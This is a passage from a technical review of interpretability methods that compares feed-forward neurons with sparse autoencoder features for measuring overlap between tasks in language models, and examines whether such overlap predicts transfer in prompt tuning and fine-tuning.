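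This estimate could be too low, because tasks can share a computation even when a feature's effects on them have opposite signs. For example, judging whether a review is positive and judging whether it is negative could use the same features with opposite effects. Matching signs also don't guarantee a shared computation. Hoang and colleagues found that removing a feature in different contexts rarely changes the output in one consistent direction, especially for features from the four in-context tasks. Reporting the overlap with and without the requirement that signs match would at least show how much that requirement changes the estimate.

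Hao and colleagues also used the feature weights learned on one dataset to choose examples for another, which gives a result to compare the overlaps with. For each target dataset, the table lists the source datasets from most to fewest shared features.

| Target | Sources (shared features) | Accuracy with each source |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | Emotions (94), restaurants (90), laptops (87) | 85.6%, 84.8%, 83.6% |
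| Restaurant reviews | Laptops (207), emotions (140), news (90) | 79.7%, 78.5%, 76.6% |
| Laptop reviews | Restaurants (207), emotions (95), news (87) | 74.7%, 76.5%, 78.2% |
| Emotions | Restaurants (140), laptops (95), news (94) | 66.8%, 66.8%, 60.9% |

Overlap ranks the sources correctly for three of the four targets, apart from one tie. For laptop reviews it ranks them backwards, and the dataset with the most overlap is the worst source. Most of the differences in accuracy are small compared with the standard error of each accuracy, which is about two points. The choice of features may also matter little. In a simpler version of the method, replacing the selected features with random ones lowered average accuracy only from 73.5% to 72.1%.

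### A stronger neuron baseline

When Hao and colleagues replaced dictionary features with hidden-state coordinates, average accuracy on the four datasets fell from 77.3% to 73.4%. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) found that classifiers built on SAE features beat those built on hidden states in most tasks. Neither comparison involves neurons in the feed-forward block.

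Arora and colleagues found that feed-forward neurons do about as well as SAE features for finding small circuits. They tested four kinds of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The simplest has only a subject ("The parents", followed by "are"). Another puts a distracting noun before the verb ("The secretaries near the cars", followed by "have"), and the other two use relative clauses. For each kind, they scored the units on 300 minimal pairs and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others.

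A circuit consists of the k highest-scoring units. To test it, they set every other unit to its average activation and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the score for the right verb minus the score for the wrong one, and "nothing" means every unit is set to its average. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 for nothing and 4.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. A second test did the reverse, setting only the circuit's units to their averages. If the circuit contains everything that matters, this should completely remove the preference for the right verb.

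The result depended on the attribution score. The first score was integrated gradients, which works like attribution patching but averages the gradient over ten steps between the two activations, so it should be more accurate. With this score, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits.

They then switched to a method called RelP, which needs only one backward pass. It computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model, where quantities such as attention patterns stay fixed at their values for the current prompt. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations, which prevents double counting. For example, if a neuron multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, multiplying each input by its gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. Halving the gradient gives 3 for each, which adds up to the correct total of 6.

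With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, and the gap between neurons and features of feed-forward SAEs closed. Neurons also came close to SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

For subject–verb agreement, at least, neuron circuits are not much larger than feature circuits. This is a problem for the idea that each feature is spread over many neurons, because a circuit would then need many neurons for every feature. The neurons don't all have one clear meaning, though. One of the most important has negative activations on plural subjects in English and, less consistently, positive ones on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

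A small circuit doesn't guarantee low overlap between unrelated tasks, since two circuits of 200 neurons could share all of them or none. The four agreement tasks couldn't test this because they all require the same grammatical skill. But Arora and colleagues got much larger circuits from the block's outputs, which suggests that hidden-state coordinates are a poor substitute for neurons, so an SAE that separates tasks better than hidden-state coordinates do might not separate them better than neurons do.

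### Easier to interpret or better at ranking?

The case for dictionary features is that they are easier to interpret than neurons and rank pairs of tasks more accurately. The results from Fereidouni and colleagues support the first claim, at least when features are compared with hidden-state coordinates. They don't establish the second, because features can lower every overlap score without improving the ranking. For example, if three pairs of tasks score 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 with neurons and 0.12, 0.06 and 0.01 with features, the ranking is the same.

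Interpretable features could still help a researcher who looks beyond the Jaccard index and reads the list of shared features. Clear descriptions can reveal that two tasks overlap only in punctuation or cheerful language, which the index doesn't show.

Testing the second claim requires a measure of relatedness that doesn't come from the overlap itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to doing this in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*. To predict which features would change most when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems, they put worked solutions in the original model's prompt and recorded which features changed. Of the 100 features that the prompt changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. The match was much worse for hidden-state coordinates.

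They then used the predicted features to estimate how much fine-tuning would change the model's performance in other subjects, and the estimates had a correlation above 0.7 with the actual changes. The actual changes are an outside standard, but they compared features with hidden-state coordinates only on the first step, predicting which units change, so the comparison doesn't show that features rank the subjects better. The score also measures how strongly the other subject activates or changes the features selected for mathematics, rather than the overlap between two active sets.

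None of the other studies ranks the same pairs of tasks by both feed-forward neurons and dictionary features and then checks both rankings against an outside standard. Ma and colleagues compared features with hidden-state coordinates by the results of fine-tuning, but they ranked training examples rather than pairs of tasks. Hao and colleagues ranked pairs of datasets and measured transfer between them, but they measured overlap only for features. Verma and colleagues measured overlap between scripts with both neurons and features and found similarly low values, which doesn't show which ranking is better.

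A researcher could test this on a few dozen pairs of tasks by scoring the neurons and features of the same layers with the same attribution method, treating each neuron's two signs as separate units. Patching could provide an independent standard. The researcher would copy activations from one task into prompts for the other and measure how much of the right behaviour they restore. The better units for measuring relatedness would be those whose ranking of the task pairs has the higher Kendall's τ with the patching results.

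## What new measurement choices do dictionary features bring?

Measuring overlap with dictionary features instead of neurons requires training or downloading an SAE before choosing a score and a cutoff. The SAE's size, sparsity and random starting weights all affect which features it contains, so two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model can give different overlap scores for the same two tasks.

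### Dictionary size

As a dictionary gets larger, some features split into narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma-2-2B in which one feature responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to interpret, but a task with lowercase prompts and a task with prompts in capitals would share neither feature, even if both tasks depend on recognising the same letter.

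Suppose tasks A and B each use 20 features in a small dictionary and share 10 of them, for a Jaccard index of 10/30, or 0.33. In a larger dictionary, five of the shared features each split into one version for A's kind of text and another for B's. Each task still uses 20 features, but they now share only five, so the index falls to 5/35, or 0.14. If all ten split, the index falls to zero, although the model hasn't changed.

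Splitting can also reverse a ranking. Suppose tasks C and D use 20 features each and share seven, for an index of 0.21. If their prompts are similar, they will tend to use the same narrow versions of the shared features, so splitting lowers their index only slightly. A and B are then the closer pair in the small dictionary, but C and D are closer in the large one. A large dictionary can therefore make tasks with similar text look more related, which is the bias that matched templates are meant to remove.

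Splitting a feature can make the overlap score more accurate in some cases. If a small dictionary has a single feature for mathematics, an algebra task and a geometry task will share it even if the model handles them differently. Splitting it into separate features for algebra and geometry would correct this.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. The larger SAEs had finer versions of features found in the smaller ones, and some entirely new features. Adding the new features to a smaller SAE improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Leaving out a feature that both tasks use makes the overlap score too low, and leaving out one that only a single task uses makes it too high.

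Large dictionaries can also combine features. In an illustration from the same paper, a small dictionary has three features for colours and three for shapes, while a large one has nine for coloured shapes. In the small dictionary, tasks about blue squares and blue circles share the "blue" feature, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.33. In the large one, each task uses a single, different feature, so the index is 0. Real features can be combinations too. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

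Fereidouni and colleagues found less overlap between classes of text with a 65,000-feature SAE than with a 16,000-feature one. This result is ambiguous because the larger dictionary might have removed false overlap or split features that the classes really shared.

### When a general feature stays silent

A general feature can also fail to fire where it should, which Chanin and colleagues named absorption. It happens because SAEs are trained to use few features at a time. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Representing "short" takes both, but the SAE can get the same reconstruction from one by adding the S direction to the "short" feature and keeping the general feature off for that word. Training favours this whenever a specific feature appears only alongside a more general one.

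They reproduced the effect in a simulation with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently, but when one fired only alongside a more common one, the SAE's version of the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was active.

The S example comes from a real SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 responds to most words that start with S but not to "short", which activates feature 1085 instead. When the model had to name the first letter of "short", removing feature 1085 had a far larger effect than removing any other feature. Removing only the part of feature 1085 that is unrelated to the letter S had hardly any effect.

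Absorption can hide real overlap. If one spelling task uses common words that have their own features and another uses rare words, the general "starts with S" feature may be active only in the second task. Absorption can also create false overlap, as polysemantic neurons do, even when a feature has a clear label. Feature 1085 encodes both the meaning of "short" and its first letter, so a spelling task and a task about people's height could share the feature while using different parts of it.

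Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count leaves out cases where the general feature fires weakly or several features replace it, so it is probably too low.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) later complicated this account. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with nested features, covering ten of 165 planned settings. No SAE recovered all the true features, and none merged the nested ones. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the learned features were typically far from the true ones, with a median best cosine similarity of 0.5–0.7 where recovery required 0.95. About ten times too many features were active. Merging may be the best solution to the training problem but not the one that training reaches. For task overlap,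 this diffuse outcome could be worse than absorption, because features that each mix parts of several true ones would often appear in the feature sets of unrelated tasks.

### Sparsity as an earlier cutoff

L0 is the average number of features active on each token. A TopK SAE fixes it directly, and other SAEs adjust it through a penalty. Either way, L0 acts as a cutoff before the researcher applies one. For example, if two tasks share a feature that would rank 150th on a typical token, an SAE that keeps 50 features per token sets that feature to zero for both tasks, and no later cutoff can recover it.

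L0 also affects what the features represent. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with L0s of 5, 11 and 18. Only the SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all the features. At 18, many of the learned features were still correct, but at 5, every one was a mixture of the known features.

An SAE with too few active features can reduce its error by mixing features. If dogs and leads often appear together but only one feature can be active, a dog feature with a little "lead" in it gives a better average reconstruction than a pure one. In the simulation, the mixed features had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit. The SAE also mixes features that rarely appear together, by subtracting one from the other.

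For SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got the best results on a large set of classification tasks with an L0 of about 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The best value isn't sharply defined, but an overlap score from a very sparse dictionary could be too low because it omits weaker features that the tasks share, or too high because it counts a mixture of features as shared when each task uses a different part of it.

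### Features active on much of the text

Even an SAE with a low L0 can have dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens and raise overlap just as widely used neurons do. Training another SAE probably won't remove them, because they seem to reflect something in the model. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions that dense features represent from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on the rest, it learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features didn't have this effect. The methods for discounting widely used neurons also apply to dense features, with the same risk of removing computation that tasks really share.

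Some dense features change meaning with the text. One pair tracked facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one passage, but healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened one feature or the other while the model continued a passage, then had another language model use reference examples to judge which feature's subject the continuation matched. The judgment was unclear in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, but in 71% when they came from elsewhere. Two tasks could therefore share such a feature while using it to track unrelated subjects. Tracking the subject might itself be a shared computation, but nearly every pair of tasks would share it.

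Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so two features can represent a single property. For an overlap score, this has the same benefits and drawbacks as splitting a neuron by sign.

### Different seeds, different features

Two SAEs can learn different features even if they differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in an SAE with 131,000 features for a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B. An overlap comparison normally uses the same dictionary for both tasks, so this doesn't directly make them look unrelated, but their overlap score does depend on the training run.

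In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each feature reappears in other SAEs. Their main experiment trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if its cosine similarity to one of that SAE's features was at least 0.7. The table compares several kinds of SAE with 16,384 features. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature.

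| SAE | Active features per token | Features that reappear in at least 95% of runs | Features that reappear in at most 5% of runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62% | 3.4% | 88% |
| TopK | 32 | 62% | 5.3% | 86% |
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 9.8% | 89% |
| TopK | 80 | 50% | 11.8% | 90% |

In TopK SAEs, raising L0 makes features less reproducible, so a researcher who raises it to avoid mixtures gives up some repeatability.

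The unstable features matter less, since removing four times as many of them as stable features still did less damage to the model. They also respond more often to surface details. Automatic descriptions mention a substring for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. A Jaccard index gives both kinds the same weight, so a shared word fragment can count as much as a shared grammatical role.

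### Why features near the cutoff decide the result

Matching features one to one may exaggerate the difference between dictionaries, because a feature in one dictionary can correspond to a combination of several in the other. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (November 2026) tests this with attribution graphs, which record how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next. The experiment used TopK SAEs for two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, a small model. Each SAE had 16,384 features and selected up to 32 per token.

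The test measured how well one run's graph could be rebuilt from another's, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for predicting no connections. One-to-one matching between runs with different seeds scored 0.22. Sparse maps, which write each feature as a combination of a few features from the other run, scored 0.57. Only 20% of the features' output directions could be matched to a single counterpart.

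Another comparison covered only the part of the first graph that involved the first run's selected features. Sparse maps scored 0.85 with all of the second run's features but 0.47 with only its selected ones. The second dictionary therefore had most of the necessary features, but selection had set many of them to zero. Restoring the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop in score, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%.

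Features near the TopK cutoff are important because small changes in their scores can cause large changes in their activations. Suppose the last selected feature has a score of 0.52 and the next has 0.51. If a slightly different SAE or prompt reverses their order, the first feature's activation drops from about 0.5 to zero and the second's rises from zero to about 0.5. A feature's margin is how far its score must move to change the selection.

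Active sets are also unreliable near the cutoff. Suppose two tasks have 100 features each and share 30, but 12 of the shared features are so close to the cutoff that each has an even chance of entering each set, independently. On average, only three of the 12 will enter both. If unshared features take the empty places, the tasks share 21 features and their Jaccard index falls from 0.18 to 0.12. Pooling over many prompts reduces this error, because a feature that misses the cutoff on one prompt may pass it on another.

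These changes in selection may have little effect on the model's output. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, setting one feature to zero changed the next layer's selected features in 74–89% of cases. But in a subject–verb agreement test on one of those pairs, the newly selected features accounted for only 8% of the change in the model's output.

### Random networks and a stricter null

An SAE can score well on common quality measures even if the model it was trained on has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict where the feature fires. For the larger models, these predictions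 were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained models. Reconstruction quality was often similar too.

Heap and colleagues suggest that text may already have a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. Features in the random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models covered more varied tokens in later layers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a much smaller share of SAE features was reproducible when they trained the SAEs on a random GPT-2 instead of a trained one.

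For task overlap, a random network gives a stricter null model than random sets of features. The researcher randomises the model's weights, trains an SAE on it with the same size and L0, and builds active sets from the same prompts with the same cutoff. The random network can't perform either task, so its overlap must come from the text, the architecture or the SAE. Suppose one pair of tasks scores 0.20 in the trained model and 0.12 in the random one, while another pair scores 0.17 and 0.05. The first pair has the higher raw score, but the second exceeds its random-network score by more (0.12 against 0.08).

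This null suits activation scores better than attribution scores, because a random network has no learned answers to explain. It doesn't account for learned representations of subject matter, so the overlap between two tasks could still exceed it just because both are about cooking. Subtracting it could also remove too much overlap if the trained model discards wording details that a random one passes on.

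A researcher could also randomise part of the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of SAEs at random values, and the partly frozen SAEs came within 3–8% of fully trained ones when classifiers used five features. If such a dictionary ranks the task pairs in the same order as a trained one, the ranking doesn't depend much on the learned features.

### Using a base model's dictionary after fine-tuning

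Researchers often compare a model before and after fine-tuning by applying the base model's SAE to both versions, which seems to work well on average. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents public SAEs for Gemma 2, reports that base-model SAEs raised the instruction-tuned model's prediction loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on that model did. The paper's tentative explanation is that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses old features, and adds some new ones that affect its predictions less. SAEs can also remain usable after pruning. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights from the attention and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, and the original SAEs still worked, though slightly less well.

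An SAE can perform well on average and still misrepresent the features that matter for a particular task. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found similar prediction losses for base and chat SAEs on a Gemma model. But the base SAE was less accurate at reconstructing the direction linked to refusing requests. Its reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original (an error of about 31 degrees), compared with 0.98 (about 11 degrees) for the chat SAE.

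*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which fine-tunes Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, argues that if the SAE is frozen, any change in its features must reflect a change in the model. That is correct, but a frozen SAE can only represent the change using features it already has. If fine-tuning creates a new direction between two old features, both may fire, and the model will appear to reuse them. A direction unlike any old feature may end up in the reconstruction error without changing which features are active. In both cases, the measured overlap between the original and fine-tuned models is too high, which favours the conclusion that fine-tuning reused existing mechanisms. Measuring reconstruction error on the task's prompts before and after fine-tuning could reveal the problem.

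A separate SAE for the fine-tuned model can represent new directions, but researchers then have to match its features to those of the base-model SAE. The two sets of active features may also differ in size, which limits their Jaccard index even with perfect matching. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for fine-tuned models had far fewer active features than base-model SAEs.

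A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for both models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes the standard design, which averages the two models' feature scores, selects the strongest features, and reconstructs each model's activations with a separate set of output directions. Each feature therefore has two output directions, and the length of its base-model direction divided by the sum of both lengths indicates which models have the feature. A value near 0.5 means that both models have it, and a value near 1 means that only the base model does.

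### Which pairs gain and which lose

| Source of distortion | Effect on overlap | Pairs most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting and combining features | Mostly lowers it | Tasks with different wording, format or subject |
| General feature silent in one task | Lowers it | Tasks with different vocabularies |
| Specific feature with an absorbed role | Raises it | Tasks that contain the same words |
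| L0 too low | Can lower or raise it | Tasks that share weak features, or use correlated ones |
| Dense features | Raise it | Nearly all pairs |
| Features near the cutoff | Mostly lower it | Tasks that share many weakly active features |
| Base dictionary after fine-tuning | Raises it | The same task before and after training |

Most distortions in neuron overlap make unrelated tasks look related. Dictionary features add several distortions that hide computation that tasks share. These mainly affect tasks with different wording, where evidence of shared computation would be most informative. Low feature overlap is therefore weak evidence that two tasks are unrelated. High overlap between tasks with different wording is better evidence that they are related, as long as dense features don't account for it.

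### Groups, averages and graded similarity

One way to undo splitting is to compare groups of similar features. To swap features between SAEs of different sizes, Leask and colleagues linked those whose directions had a cosine similarity above a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma) and treated each connected group as a unit. For task overlap, a task could count as using a group if it uses any of the group's members. This would regroup the five split features of tasks A and B and restore their index of 0.33. But the threshold is another cutoff, and a chain of similar features can place two that have little in common in the same group.

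The features in a group should have similar directions rather than similar firing patterns. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that the two kinds of similarity can disagree completely. For example, context-specific versions of a feature may have the same direction but never fire on the same token. Grouping by direction won't fix absorption, however. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S direction, far below either threshold.

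Averaging the overlap score over several seeds and dictionary sizes, and reporting its range, would show how much the score depends on the choice of SAE, but it can't correct an error that every SAE makes. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from several seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. They should give more repeatable scores, but they may leave out something real, because the unstable features, though they rarely reappeared individually, together covered much the same low-dimensional region of activation space in every run.

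Graded similarity removes the need to decide whether two features are the same. Suvorikova and colleagues give each feature a weight equal to its share of the total squared activation, then find the way to turn one dictionary's weights into the other's with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for moving weight between two features is 2 − 2s, where s is their similarity. If another SAE has absorbed 20% of a general feature's squared activation into a specific one, then in their idealised model 80% of the general feature's weight moves to its general counterpart and 20% to the specific feature.

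The same method could compare two tasks within one dictionary, using similarity of direction. Suppose that all features have equal weight, that the two versions of each split feature have a similarity of 0.9, and that all other pairs of features have a similarity of 0. Before the split, half the weight stays in place and half moves a distance of 2, which gives a graded score of 1.00. After the split, a quarter stays in place, a quarter moves a distance of 0.2 and half moves a distance of 2, which gives a score of 1.05. The graded score barely changes, while the Jaccard index falls by more than half. However, squared activation gives the most weight to features that fire strongly and often, so dense features could dominate the result unless the researcher discounts them.

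## Does overlap predict transfer, interference or reuse in fine-tuning?

Researchers need an outcome measured separately from overlap to judge which units and which cutoff best rank pairs of tasks by relatedness. That outcome could be transfer (training on one task improves another), interference (training on one task harms another) or reuse (the model learns a task with a mechanism it already had). Most published tests measure transfer.

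### Transferring a trained prompt

Su and colleagues tested whether overlap predicts transfer on 17 tasks of six types. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a "soft prompt" for each task, which is 100 vectors placed before the text. To measure transfer, they used one task's soft prompt on another task without further training. They then gave the model each soft prompt with no task text, recorded which neurons were active in the top three layers, and measured overlap as the cosine between two prompts' sets of active neurons.

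For each target task, they ranked the source tasks by overlap and by transfer. The average Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.50 in RoBERTa-large, which could only do the 13 classification tasks, and 0.37 in the much larger T5-XXL. A similarity measure that compares the soft prompts' vectors instead of neurons did almost as well, with 0.45 and 0.34.

The correlation was higher in smaller models (0.65 in RoBERTa-base and 0.53 in T5-small). Su and colleagues suggest that large models have many redundant neurons, so two prompts can activate different neurons that serve the same function. When they trained three soft prompts per task and counted only the neurons that all three activated, the correlation in T5-XXL rose to 0.46.

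Tasks of the same type tend to overlap more and to transfer better, so an overlap score could predict transfer fairly well even if it reflected only task type. For example, a sentiment task in RoBERTa-large has 12 possible source tasks, five of which are also sentiment tasks. If the rankings by overlap and by transfer both put those five first and were otherwise random, their correlation would average 0.73. The table compares such estimates with the reported correlations.

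| Type of target task | RoBERTa-large | Type alone | T5-XXL | Type alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (6 tasks) | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Inference between sentences (3) | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Ethical judgment (2) | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrase (2) | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Question answering (2) | – | – | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Summarisation (2) | – | – | 0.11 | 0.18 |
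| Average over tasks | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

In RoBERTa-large, neuron overlap predicts transfer about as well as a list of task types would. This comparison somewhat overstates how well task type predicts transfer, because transfer doesn't follow type perfectly. In T5-XXL, for instance, prompts for question answering and summarisation also worked to some extent on sentiment tasks. In that model, overlap predicted transfer better than type for question answering and worse for sentiment. Overlap was also the better predictor on average in the smaller models, and in T5-XXL with the three-prompt version.

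### The same-task ceiling

Su and colleagues also measured how much two soft prompts for the same task overlap when only the random seed differs.

| Model | Same task | Same type | Different type |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 39.4% | 28.2% | 21.4% |
| T5-XXL | 62.0% | 52.7% | 46.1% |

In RoBERTa-large, even the same task reaches an overlap of only 39%, so 28% between two tasks is not as low as it sounds. This same-task ceiling is the highest score a researcher can reasonably expect from two tasks that use identical mechanisms. It also makes models easier to compare. Same-type tasks overlap almost twice as much in T5-XXL as in RoBERTa-large, but in both models their score is about 40% of the way from the different-type average to the ceiling.

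A ceiling can also show that a score is useless. In the bottom three layers of RoBERTa-large, two prompts for the same task overlapped by 42.8%, while prompts for different tasks of the same type overlapped by 43.3%. A ranking based on those layers therefore could not reliably identify even the same task.

Each task needs its own ceiling, because some active sets are more repeatable than others. Suppose tasks A and B each have a ceiling of 0.40 and task C has a ceiling of 0.90. A overlaps with B by 0.30 and with C by 0.35, so A looks closer to C. One correction divides the overlap by the square root of the product of the two ceilings. This gives 0.30/√(0.40 × 0.40) = 0.75 for A and B, and 0.35/√(0.40 × 0.90) = 0.58 for A and C, so A now looks closer to B. If chance overlap is large, the researcher should first subtract it from both the overlap and the ceilings.

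The ceiling should also include the kinds of variation that separate the two tasks' prompts, because changing only the seed leaves out differences in wording. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared circuits for variants of one task that differed in complexity, syntax or subject. The Jaccard index for the top 5% of connections averaged between 0.30 and 0.66, depending on the task, the model and the kind of variation. If two tasks differ in syntax, a score of 0.40 may be close to the ceiling.

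### Keeping only predictive neurons

In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) improved the overlap score by counting fewer neurons. They scored each neuron by how accurately its activation predicts the right label. For a two-label task, they took the neuron's average activation on the training data as a baseline and predicted one label above it and the other below it. A neuron that is right 85% of the time scores 0.85, and so does one that is right 15% of the time, because reversing its predictions would make them 85% accurate. They called the highest-scoring neurons "skill neurons".

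On seven tasks in RoBERTa-base, restricting the overlap to the target task's top 20% of skill neurons raised its correlation with prompt transfer from 0.53 to 0.71. Task type alone would give a correlation of about 0.54, so the restricted score seems to reflect more than task type. But each target task has only six possible sources, so the improvement is uncertain.

This result shows that the choice of neurons matters, but not that polysemantic neurons caused the original errors. A neuron that separates positive from negative reviews counts as a skill neuron even if it also responds to Korean text. The restriction also removes neurons that are active regardless of the label, including monosemantic ones that respond to the prompt format. Because the restriction uses the target task's neurons, it also makes the score directional, which could improve predictions by itself because transfer is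 often directional too. To isolate the effect of polysemanticity, researchers would have to compare skill neurons that have one function with equally predictive ones that have several.

### Training some neurons and freezing the rest

Prompt transfer leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it may not predict what happens in fine-tuning. Leng and Xiong (2024) tested fine-tuning in Llama-2-7B in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*. They scored each feed-forward neuron by the absolute value of activation times gradient, trained only the top-scoring neurons for a group of three tasks, and tested the model on three other tasks.

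Results on the other tasks generally improved as the researchers trained more neurons, and overlap rose too. But a looser cutoff raises overlap by itself and also gives the model more weights to train. In a second experiment, they therefore fixed the number of trained neurons and varied only how many also belonged to the test tasks' sets. The table shows the results for training 10% of neurons. The untrained column averages the original model's scores on the same test tasks.

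| Trained on → tested on | Untrained | 10% overlap | 100% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification → classification | 52.4 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Generation → generation | 15.3 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| Generation → classification | 52.4 | 78.2 | 79.5 |

More overlap helped in every row, but only by 1.3 to 2.0 points, and nearly all of the improvement was present at 10% overlap. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with this one. When Leng and Xiong trained a random 10% of neurons on each classification task itself, the average for the same three tasks rose only from 52.4 to 54.3. It's unclear why training a mostly unrelated set of neurons on different tasks would raise that average to 80.2.

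The experiment also changes which neurons the researchers train while keeping the tasks the same. It therefore shows that training the test task's neurons helps slightly, but it doesn't show that tasks whose neurons naturally overlap transfer better.

Overlap didn't guarantee transfer either. At the 10% cutoff, the neurons for classification training tasks and generation test tasks had a Jaccard index of 0.13, but training on classification didn't improve generation. In the opposite direction, the index was 0.12, and training on generation did help with classification.

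Leng and Xiong found a stronger relationship with another measure, the similarity between the weights of the training task's neurons and the test task's neurons after fine-tuning. Its rank correlation with test performance was between 0.71 and 0.83. However, each correlation is based on only six models, three trained on classification and three on generation. If performance separated those two groups, a measure that only separated them too would have an average correlation of 0.77. The measure also uses the fine-tuned weights, so it can't be used to predict performance before training.

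### Choosing training data by overlap

Ma and colleagues selected training examples by their dictionary features, then repeated the selection with feed-forward neurons on a mixed instruction dataset of 270,000 examples. They used generalised Jaccard to compare each candidate example's activations with the average activations for a few examples of the target task. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores after fine-tuning on the selected 5%.

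| Training data | General knowledge | Reasoning | Multilingual questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 63.1 | 71.3 | 66.6 |
| Random 5% | 64.2 | 64.3 | 69.8 | 66.1 |
| 5% chosen with neurons | 63.6 | 63.3 | 71.0 | 66.0 |
| 5% chosen with dictionary features | 64.8 | 64.2 | 72.6 | 67.2 |
| Whole dataset | 64.6 | 64.3 | 72.7 | 67.2 |

Selecting training examples with features gave better results than selecting them with neurons on all three benchmarks. Selecting with neurons was no better on average than picking examples at random, and both gave a lower average score than no training. Most of the features' advantage over random selection came from the multilingual questions.

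This is one of the few comparisons that tests features and feed-forward neurons against an outside outcome, but it put the neurons at a disadvantage. The neuron score used only the absolute value of the gate part of each activation, so it ignored much of what determines a gated neuron's output. A third version, based on the layer's output vector, averaged 65.2. Its scores are identical on every benchmark to those of a rival method that used cosine similarity, so they probably reflect a change of formula as well as units. On another dataset, switching from generalised Jaccard to cosine lowered the average for dictionary features by 2.5 points, twice the gap between features and neurons in the table.

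The clearest evidence that overlap predicts fine-tuning results comes from the most and least similar examples. Fine-tuning on the most similar 5% raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 55.5% to 67.9%, while fine-tuning on the least similar 5% lowered it to 33.1%. The least similar examples may also be unusual in other ways, such as format or quality, so a simpler measure might have identified them too.

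### Help, interference or neither

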